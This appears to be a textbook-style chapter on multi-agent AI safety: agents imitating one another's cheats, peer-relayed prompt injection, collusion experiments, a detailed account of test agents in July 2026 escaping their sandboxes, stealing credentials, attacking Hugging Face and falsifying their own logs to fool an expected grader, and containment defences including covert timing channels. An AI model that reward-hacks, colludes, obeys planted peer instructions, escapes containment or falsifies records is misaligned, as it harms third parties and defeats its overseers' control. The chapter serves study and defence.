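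Hu and colleagues also derive when cheating grows as agents copy from one another. Let *x*(*t*) be the share of cheats among the passing solutions in round *t*, and let each agent see *k* of those solutions. θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and *u*₀ is the chance that it solves the task after seeing none. While cheats are rare, an agent sees one with a probability of about *k*·*x*(*t*). New cheats then appear at a rate of about *k*·θ₁·*x*(*t*), alongside honest solutions at a rate of about *u*₀, so

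*x*(*t*+1) ≈ *R*·*x*(*t*), where *R* = *k*·θ₁/*u*₀.

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five examples and θ₁ is 10%. If they can solve 80% of tasks honestly, *R* is about 0.6 and the cheating dies out, but if they can solve only 30%, *R* is about 1.7 and it spreads. In the experiments, cheating did persist longer on hard tasks, and in one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it grew after the original cheater had left.

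An orchestrator can make this worse without cheating itself. After seeing the cheating agent's record of passed tests, several orchestrators in the study gave it more work than they gave an honest version of the same agent. Review by a separate agent blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when told that the code had passed. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

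Imitation has also appeared outside planned experiments. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents shared a message board. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one agent reasoned that the exploit was out of scope but that its peers were doing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

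### Orders from peers and planted instructions

Agents also do what their peers tell them. Hu and colleagues had their cheating models write plans for honest coding agents, which saw the plan but no cheating code. When the planner could revise its plan, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 41% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 14%, compared with none under an honest planner. Redwood Research suggests that training may contribute, because developers train models to carry out other agents' requests as subagents, and the models may learn to comply with peers in general.

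An attacker can exploit this. At the health-device company, suppose a support agent reads bug reports from the public and writes tickets for the coding agents, but can't change the code itself. An attacker hides an instruction in a report, and the support agent includes it in a ticket. The instruction then reaches a coding agent that can change the website. If the instruction includes a request to copy it into the shared notes file, other agents will read it later. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) names three conditions for this sort of failure: agents pass messages to each other, they trust each other, and nothing checks the messages.

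The support agent has almost no access, but it can mislead the coding agent, which has broad access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The access check confirms that the coding agent is allowed to change the code, but does not establish on whose behalf it is acting. The coding agent may also be less suspicious of a colleague than of a stranger. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes a study in which models that resisted a malicious instruction given directly followed the same instruction when it came from a peer.

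*Morris-II*, an experiment with email assistants, showed that such text can spread through many steps. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, which used 2,000 messages from employees of the energy company Enron and a planted message that asked assistants to copy it into their replies and add private information. Over a chain of 20 steps, the success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models are now old and the test system was closed, so the experiment shows that the spread is possible, not that it is common.

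Results with newer models are more encouraging. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas in one of six agents working on a shared coding project and checked whether the others adopted them in their memory files. The researchers had refined the wording over many generations to make the ideas spread. A harmless enthusiasm for whale conservation generally spread better than harmful ideas. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent directly. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

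Engineers can add several other defences:

- **Authenticated senders.** The harness attaches a verified identity to each message, so a support agent can't pose as the orchestrator. This doesn't help if the real sender has passed on an attacker's words.
- **Restricted message formats.** The support agent may send only a product name, a version number and a choice from a list of faults. That leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but it also removes the customer's description, which a coding agent may need.
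- **Peer messages as data.** Developers can separate instructions from other text and train models to rank instructions by their source. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that these methods do not directly deal with text that an agent saves to a file and the harness loads again later. According to Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, poisoned memory can affect an unrelated session weeks afterwards.

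Labelling peer messages as data is also unlikely to stop imitation, because an agent can find an example useful without treating it as an order. When Vaid told GPT-4.1 agents that the record was for information only, 80% still copied the cheat, compared with 86% without the note.

The confused deputy problem needs a different fix. Ma and colleagues' fix for restricted information, which attaches the original requester's permissions to each request, would also work here. A ticket based on a public bug report would then have only the public's permissions, regardless of its text, and any change to the website would need separate approval.

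### Experiments on collusion

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, looked for collusion in cooperative tasks such as assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with a group that had only a public one. They calculated each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have got by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it got. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret.

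Without any instruction to collude, the private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show some increase by chance if the channel had no effect. An AI judge found the conversations clearly more collusive in only 2 of the 19. In the paper's own example of an unprompted conversation, two agents agree not to take the same task, which is ordinary teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. When they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models.

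Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose harmless actions. A monitor that reads only messages would flag those agents, and could miss a pair that gained an advantage through messages that looked innocent. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their hidden aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

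Telling agents not to collude may do little to prevent it. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues with pairs of competing sellers, in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but an external enforcement mechanism did.

### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

Many plans for supervising agents rely on other AI systems as checkers, and would fail if the checkers colluded with the agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can readily prevent such collusion, even with systems far more capable than people. He later republished the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

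Drexler describes collusion as easy when the participants are few and similar, talk freely, meet repeatedly while observing each other's actions, know all this about their situation, and can carry out their scheme even if some refuse to join. Designers can reverse each condition. They can use many systems with different histories, information and goals, limit which systems communicate with each other, and have a fixed model make each decision in a single move, with no memory of earlier decisions. They can also arrange the work so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

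He adds that designers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals give better answers, varied critics find more faults, and sparse communication avoids unwanted dependencies. Preventing collusion would then take little extra effort, and people could get trustworthy answers from a set of systems without trusting any one of them.

The argument depends on the critics differing in practice. If each of twenty critics independently has a 20% chance of exposing a deception, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance rises to 80%. Copies can also coordinate without communicating. In Lee's markets, all 220 Claude sellers chose the same opening price with no information about their rivals, so limiting communication would not have prevented it.

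Using models from different companies may help, but the models could still share habits because developers train them on much of the same human writing. Lee's results are mixed. Markets with four different models averaged 0.02 on the profit index, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, but markets that combined Gemini and Claude averaged 0.92, higher than either model alone. The sellers were instructed to act as rivals, so opposed goals did not reliably keep prices down. Vaid's results show how adding a different model could help. A team of GPT-5.6 Luna agents with one Claude Opus 5.5 agent would probably have had at least one member that reported the faulty test.

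Repeated contact can also give agents a reason to protect each other. An agent has nothing to gain later by protecting another in a single decision, but agents that work together for months can return favours. Shared notes can preserve the history even if each model starts fresh. Drexler's proposal avoids this problem by using question-answering systems with fixed models and controlled inputs, unlike a long-running team of agents with a common memory.

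The deepest disagreement is about much more capable systems. Critics argue that if twenty such systems would each do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they will find a way to cooperate that the designers did not foresee. Giving them exactly opposite goals would remove the shared benefit, but developers can't set a model's goals that precisely. Drexler rejects the assumption that advanced AI must consist of entities with lasting goals of their own, rather than systems that each perform a bounded task. Experiments with current models can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what kind of systems developers go on to build.

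The health-device company could adopt part of the proposal now. It could buy the reviewing agent from a different developer, start it fresh for each change, give it no access to the coding agents' notes and score it on the faults it finds. The reviewing agent's reports would also have to be able to block a release, or it would be like the DeepMind agents that complained without effect. The company can't separate the coding agents from one another as fully, because they need a shared code base.

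## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

People can keep agents apart only if they know every channel between them. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents communicated through a channel the company had not meant to give them. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to build a working attack, then prove that it works by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked on hundreds of different tasks, and many had the same task as others. They were not a team, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate.

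### From a stray note to an attack

The trouble began during training, two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it could not open. While looking for a workaround, it left a stray file in an internal service that many agents shared. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the same service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, partly with the help of what they had read there.

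On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service, and on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down. OpenAI's staff found signs of the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was.

The rebuild erased the old messages, but agents were communicating again by 8 July. Late that evening, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked other agents for ideas. Its post started the incident's main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

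On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, and early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

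Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation. Staff linked the two cases the next day, when they found stolen Hugging Face login details, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July and, on 25 July, stopped training the main model involved.

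### How large it was, and what the agents were looking for

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

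The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the known damage was limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

OpenAI's and METR's investigations differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because the published description of ExploitGym led them to conclude that a grader would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this grader worked. Some agents may also have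 wanted solutions, but METR's account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

OpenAI had not set up any such grader, so the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting the flags. They expected a check but still did not work honestly, and they spent much of their effort looking for ways to fool it. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the grader, not people.

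### Why OpenAI thinks it happened

OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it attributes the incident to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the four contributing patterns OpenAI has named are reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

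The reward hacking started in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that such cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Some training tasks were also broken, so the model sometimes earned rewards for getting around an obstacle that should not have been there.

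Persistence mattered because many ExploitGym tasks may have no honest solution. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. The figures don't separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of agents spending longer on it, since an agent that solves its task quickly has less opportunity to find the board.

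The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have solved some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways.

OpenAI attributes the communication to permitted teamwork carrying over into forbidden teamwork. It trains its models to split work among subagents and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and this cooperation helps them succeed. During training, some agents also left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to cooperate, even though the official tool was switched off. The cooperation sometimes helped them complete the task, so training reinforced it.

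The research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed, so the agents that ran on that model could have learned the habit without having any of the old messages. That would explain why erasing the messages in July did not help for long. The agent that started the main board seems not to have known that other boards existed.

The evidence for the carry-over is suggestive but incomplete. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which agents learned to share data because the data earned them rewards, whether or not they had ever practised permitted teamwork. OpenAI could test the two explanations by training two otherwise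 similar models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and comparing how often each improvises a channel, but it has not reported doing so.

### Agents that joined and agents that refused

The adoption of goals is clearest in how the agents organised themselves on the board. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newcomer set up several large projects to deceive the expected grader and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. It was in effect an orchestrator, though no human had appointed it, and it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

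It also assigned recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments, which gave the others useful information.

When the attack on Hugging Face began, agents quickly joined it. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours and found that more than 90% joined. Many first noted that the attack was outside their task. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes one agent that called using a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized" and said it could be risky but might still lead to the solution.

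Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that a minority of agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical and outside the scope of their task. According to METR's figures, fewer than 54 of the 533 agents stayed out. The number that refused may be lower still, since some of those agents may have been busy with other projects. The refusals did not stop the attack, but they show that agents with the same training in the same situation did not all make the same decision.

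### What kind of failure it was

Collusion is the best single description of what the agents did. They cooperated despite clear instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that they would fail if they did anything else. The experiments in which agents put their own tasks at risk are the strongest evidence that this cooperation depended on others taking part, because an agent that ruins its own run to learn about the grader gains nothing unless another agent uses the result. But many of those agents had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the grader to fail them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

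The conditions were also close to those in which Drexler expects collusion to be easy. Nearly all the participants were copies of one model, and they communicated freely for days. The main difference is that there were hundreds of them, and he expects large numbers to make collusion harder.

Imitation and obedience probably both helped the attack grow, but they are hard to separate in the record. The agent that continued with an out-of-scope exploit because its peers were doing the same looks like a case of imitation, but in the fuller quotation in Mint, it also gave the impossibility of its task as a reason. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of agents to over 90% after agents first managed to read private data, but that success also gave every agent a new tool, so they had a reason to join even without copying anyone.

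METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to the self-appointed orchestrator. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half, and the figure doesn't show how many agents carried out their assignments. METR notes that agents may have taken their peers' requests as instructions, but it could not rerun the group to find out because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident.

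Coordination failure explains less of the incident, because many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. Working together did make them more effective, and METR believes they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The 4 July outage is a better example of coordination failure, because the combined traffic of many agents caused it. The outage also exposed the agents' intrusion.

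This could not have happened at such a scale without a failure of containment. OpenAI had separated the agents' sandboxes but gave them a common service, assuming they would use it only as intended. The agents used it to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes. They needed only ordinary access to leave notes on the first message board. The health-device company's coding agents could do the same in their shared test system.

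One part of containment held. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents did not copy their models out of OpenAI's systems. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could still shut them down once it knew what was happening.

### What the investigators could not establish

Three people from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had agreed to review the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They could not ask how the behaviour had developed in training or whether the agents would have done something worse, which are probably the two most important questions for preventing a repeat. The Institute for Security and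 Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that the review was never meant to be a full investigation of root causes.

Within those limits, METR had unusually good access. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and METR estimates that its data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited how much of the reasoning METR could quote. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that a wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its editorial judgements, but it stands by its conclusions.

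The larger weakness is that no human could read so much text, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate to within the stated margins, because they rest on large data files and simple searches. The accounts of why particular agents acted as they did are less certain.

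OpenAI's report covers a longer period but gives outsiders less to check. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises it for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The claims about training, including the carry-over from permitted teamwork, therefore depend on OpenAI's reading of records that the outside investigators did not examine.

A separate case suggests that the behaviour was not limited to ExploitGym. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to a web research task, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. The people who found the posts believe that this was a different group of agents, but they had no access to the agents' reasoning.

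### The UN panel's assessment and its critics

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The panel, which has 40 members from all regions, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control. The system's goal must conflict with what people want, the system must be capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings must leave it room to do so. He says that all three were present together in the incident.

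The panel distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more capable. But if its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what people intended, greater capability can make the problem worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's judgement that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", namely to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or make recommendations, but it warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

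Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this blames the model. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do: the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts followed. They also warn against treating agents' messages as evidence of intentions. A model writes text that is plausible given its training and input, so an agent's message about a "sacrifice" for the group does not establish a motive. The panel noted that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues argue that the brief does not consistently use them that way.

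The Social Europe article reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that the agents broke out to serve their assigned task, so they were being obedient and responsibility remains with the people who set the task. It proposes the ability to refuse a task as a test of real agency. The article also reports that some agents refused to take part in their peers' project, which fits poorly with its conclusion, although they were not refusing the test that OpenAI had given them.

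The warning about motives is a good reason to give less weight to striking quotations, including the one about peers that looks like imitation. It matters less for findings based on actions, such as the share of agents that joined the attack or the servers they entered. The argument about blame is partly compatible with the panel's account. OpenAI's own evidence shows that its training rewarded cheating, and the panel attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and access. The two sides differ more over the remedy, since Tucker and colleagues want to rely more on legal liability. Whoever is liable, engineers would still have to repair network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, the four layers in which the panel found failures.

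## Containment: limiting what a group of agents can reach

Two of those four layers, network isolation and credential handling, belong to containment, meaning technical limits on what agents can reach, change or communicate with. Engineers usually contain a single agent in a sandbox, where it can access only the files, programs and network addresses its task requires. A mistake or a planted instruction can then do damage only inside the sandbox.

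Sandboxing each agent separately is not enough for a group. Suppose one agent at the health-device company can read customer records but can't reach the internet, and another can reach the internet but can't read the records. Each sandbox looks safe on its own, but if both agents can edit the same notes file, the first can copy a record into it and the second can send the record out. Agents that can communicate have, in effect, the combined access of the whole group. An engineer therefore has to look for every resource that one agent can change and another can observe, because any such resource could carry a message.

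In OpenAI's case, agents used a store of software packages as a message board. They needed the store to install programs, so OpenAI gave them a shared login, which also let them leave files there. When staff repaired the service in early July, they removed the shared login from new jobs and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make, but agents could still exchange messages through it.

### Non-interference

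The strict standard for keeping two parties apart is non-interference, which the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Agent A does not interfere with agent B if nothing A does makes any difference to what B can observe. To state this exactly, take any sequence *w* of actions by the two agents, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with A's actions deleted. Non-interference holds if

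view_B(*w*) = view_B(*w*′) for every possible *w*,

where view_B is everything that B observes.

If agent B can observe time, preventing agent A from interfering with B means blocking much more than messages. When A runs a heavy test on a shared machine and B's test takes longer as a result, A has interfered with B. If A can make the machine busy or idle once a second and B can notice, A can send B one bit per second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes to send, and a log of the agents' messages would not record the transfer.

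Practical systems only approximate this standard. Programs that share a processor, disk or network nearly always affect one another's speed, and preventing that would require separate hardware for each agent or fixed time slots that sit idle when they aren't needed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to communicate through shared hardware. OpenAI responded in part by having its monitors look for attempts to collaborate, which suggests that blocking every such channel is difficult.

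Complete non-interference would also make a team useless, because the reviewing agent can't do its job if the coding agents' work doesn't affect what it observes. A more realistic aim is to list the channels the job needs, such as proposed changes going to the reviewing agent and verdicts coming back, then block the others as far as possible and watch for any that remain.

### Machines, networks and logins

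A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Many sandboxes instead use containers, which are lighter but share an operating system, so a flaw in that system can expose all of them. Before the incident, OpenAI's research environment ran each job in its own container. Afterwards, OpenAI required all of these jobs to run in small virtual machines.

A firewall outside the virtual machine should deny all network connections except those on an approved list. In July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls at first stopped it. The agent then got out indirectly through the package store, which could make outside connections of its own.

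Each agent should also have its own credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. Staff can then tell which agent did what, and can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Credentials should expire quickly. In July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. If those credentials had expired fifteen minutes after they were issued, they would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found them. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes IBM tools that issue short-lived credentials and record both the agent and the person it acts for. This record helps with the confused deputy problem, because a later check can consider who made the original request.

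Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its current task needs. A coding agent repairing text-message reminders does not need payment records, even if it needed them yesterday, so access has to change with each task.

Segmentation divides a network into zones with separate logins and firewalls, so that breaking into one zone does not give access to the next. The health-device company could separate its test system, code base and live website this way. At Hugging Face, the agents started in servers that process datasets, then gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster of machines and a privileged foothold in another. Stronger barriers between those zones might have limited the breach.

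### Enforcing the limits from outside

A checking program in an agent's workspace is stronger than a written instruction, but an agent that can run code there may be able to alter or bypass the program. Engineers therefore try to run such checks somewhere the agent can't change.

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells this idea as a product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it announced on 28 September (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA compared the platform to web browsers, which became much safer once they isolated each page in a sandbox and stopped trusting its code. The platform's main part is the open-source software OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, each sandbox has a supervisor outside the agent's workload that denies access by default and checks outgoing requests. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same service. It also keeps the real credentials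 and adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks. The limits still apply when an agent runs code it has written or starts other programs.

OpenShell also includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundaries. If it doesn't, the prover produces a specific action that would cross them. For a group, an engineer would want to run this check on the combined permissions of all agents that can communicate, since checking each agent separately would miss the notes-file problem.

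The other part, Sentry, runs on a separate chip. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that this chip sits on the path between an agent and its model in NVIDIA's reference design. An agent needs the model for each new decision, so cutting the path would stop it from choosing its next step, but programs it had already started could keep running. NVIDIA says Sentry can also quarantine the whole workload within milliseconds. Sentry requires supported hardware, while OpenShell can be extended to other companies' chips.

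The evidence for these claims comes mostly from NVIDIA. In one experiment, agents tried to get permission to change a protected code repository over ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. Biometric Update reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which OpenShell then rejected. No agent changed the repository. This shows how one layer can block a mistake made by another, but twelve sessions are too few to show that breaches are rare. Even if one session in five normally ended in a breach, the chance of seeing none in twelve would be about 7%.

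NVIDIA also told Reuters that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. A rule that let agents download packages but not upload anything would probably have stopped the first message board. It is less clear that the platform would have stopped the escape to the internet, because the agents exploited unknown flaws in a service they had permission to use, and a supervisor that checks permissions can still let through a request that triggers such a flaw. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* adds that the platform won't stop agents from being dishonest or making mistakes, and customers have to write the rules themselves.

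### One request at the gate

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, propose a stricter separation between reasoning and execution. In their design, the model never issues a command. It submits a proposed action, which they call an intent, with a written justification, and separate software decides whether to carry it out. The decision rule is

*E* = *E*_policy(*i*, *s*, *P*) ∧ *E*_consistency(*i*, *J*, *ŝ*),

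where *i* is the intent, *s* the actual state of the system, *P* the company's policies, *J* the justification and *ŝ* the version of the system's state that the model received. That version leaves out identifying details such as network addresses. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the software acts only if both return 1.

The health-device company could combine this design with separate credentials. Suppose a coding agent is trying to fix the reminders that broke when another agent renamed the "phone" field to "mobile".

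1. The agent proposes copying the old phone numbers into the "mobile" field of a customer database, and gives the failing reminders as its reason.
2. Its virtual machine has no connection to any database, so the proposal can go only to the gate, which attaches the agent's verified identity and its current task.
3. The gate looks up the database and finds that it is the live one. Company policy forbids coding agents from changing live customer data, so the gate rejects the proposal.
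4. The agent proposes the same change to a test copy. This passes the policy check. It also passes the consistency check, because copying phone numbers fits the stated reason. A proposal to delete customer accounts would not.
5. The gate logs in to the test copy with a credential that expires after ten minutes and makes the change. The agent never handles the credential.
6. The gate records the proposal, the reason, the decision and the action, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous record. If someone later alters a record, its fingerprint no longer matches.

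In He and Yu's own test on cloud infrastructure, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency check rejected the other 7%. A company would also need to know how many safe proposals these checks reject, since rejecting every proposal would block all the unsafe ones too.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions, two of which are especially hard to meet with a group of agents. The first is that every change goes through the gate. An assumption of this kind failed in July, when agents found a route nobody had intended. The second is that the gate has all the information relevant to its decision. Checking the actual state helps with this. If one agent has already added the page of purchases by customer number, the gate could reject another agent's name lookup because the two together would reveal who bought what. But someone at the company must first have written a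 rule against linking names to purchases.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent breaches, detect them and limit the damage. To keep customer records inside the health-device company, these might be a firewall, an alarm for unusually large transfers and a quick way to cancel credentials. They are independent only if no single failure can disable them all. They would not be independent if the same administrator login controlled all three, because an agent that stole it could turn them all off.

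OpenAI's changes to its research systems follow this principle:

| Goal | What went wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents off the internet | Agents had no direct connection, but a service they could use did | Approved destinations only, enforced by separate firewalls that agents' jobs are not supposed to be able to alter |
| Keep each agent in its sandbox | Agents took control of the machines hosting their sandboxes | Virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster |
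| Keep separate tasks apart | Agents shared a service and a login | OpenAI removed the package store from this environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services |
| Find weaknesses early | Agents found flaws that OpenAI did not know about | Regular attacks on the system by OpenAI's own agents |

These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training had to find obscure information without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that after its searches failed, the agent tested its network restrictions, found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had a safety case for this work, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any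 attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models, then blocked network access at two layers.

Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that month, describes the replacement as an "offline world". Agents practise on a large stored copy of web material, so their actions can't affect real websites. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains wider access.

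### What containment costs

Checking each request takes little time. He and Yu's gate added a median of 12.4 milliseconds per request, which would delay an agent that made 5,000 requests in a day by about a minute in total. They also cite a similar system, the Open Agent Passport, whose median of 53 milliseconds would delay the same agent by less than five minutes.

Handling missing permissions takes much more time. If each of the twenty coding agents needs extra access twice a day and the human supervisor spends five minutes on each request, that takes 200 minutes a day. The supervisor would be tempted to approve broad access in advance, which defeats the purpose of least privilege. Aethelgard, a system that He and Yu mention, learns which tools each task needs. This could save time, but the system can make mistakes, so the company would still need fixed limits around it.

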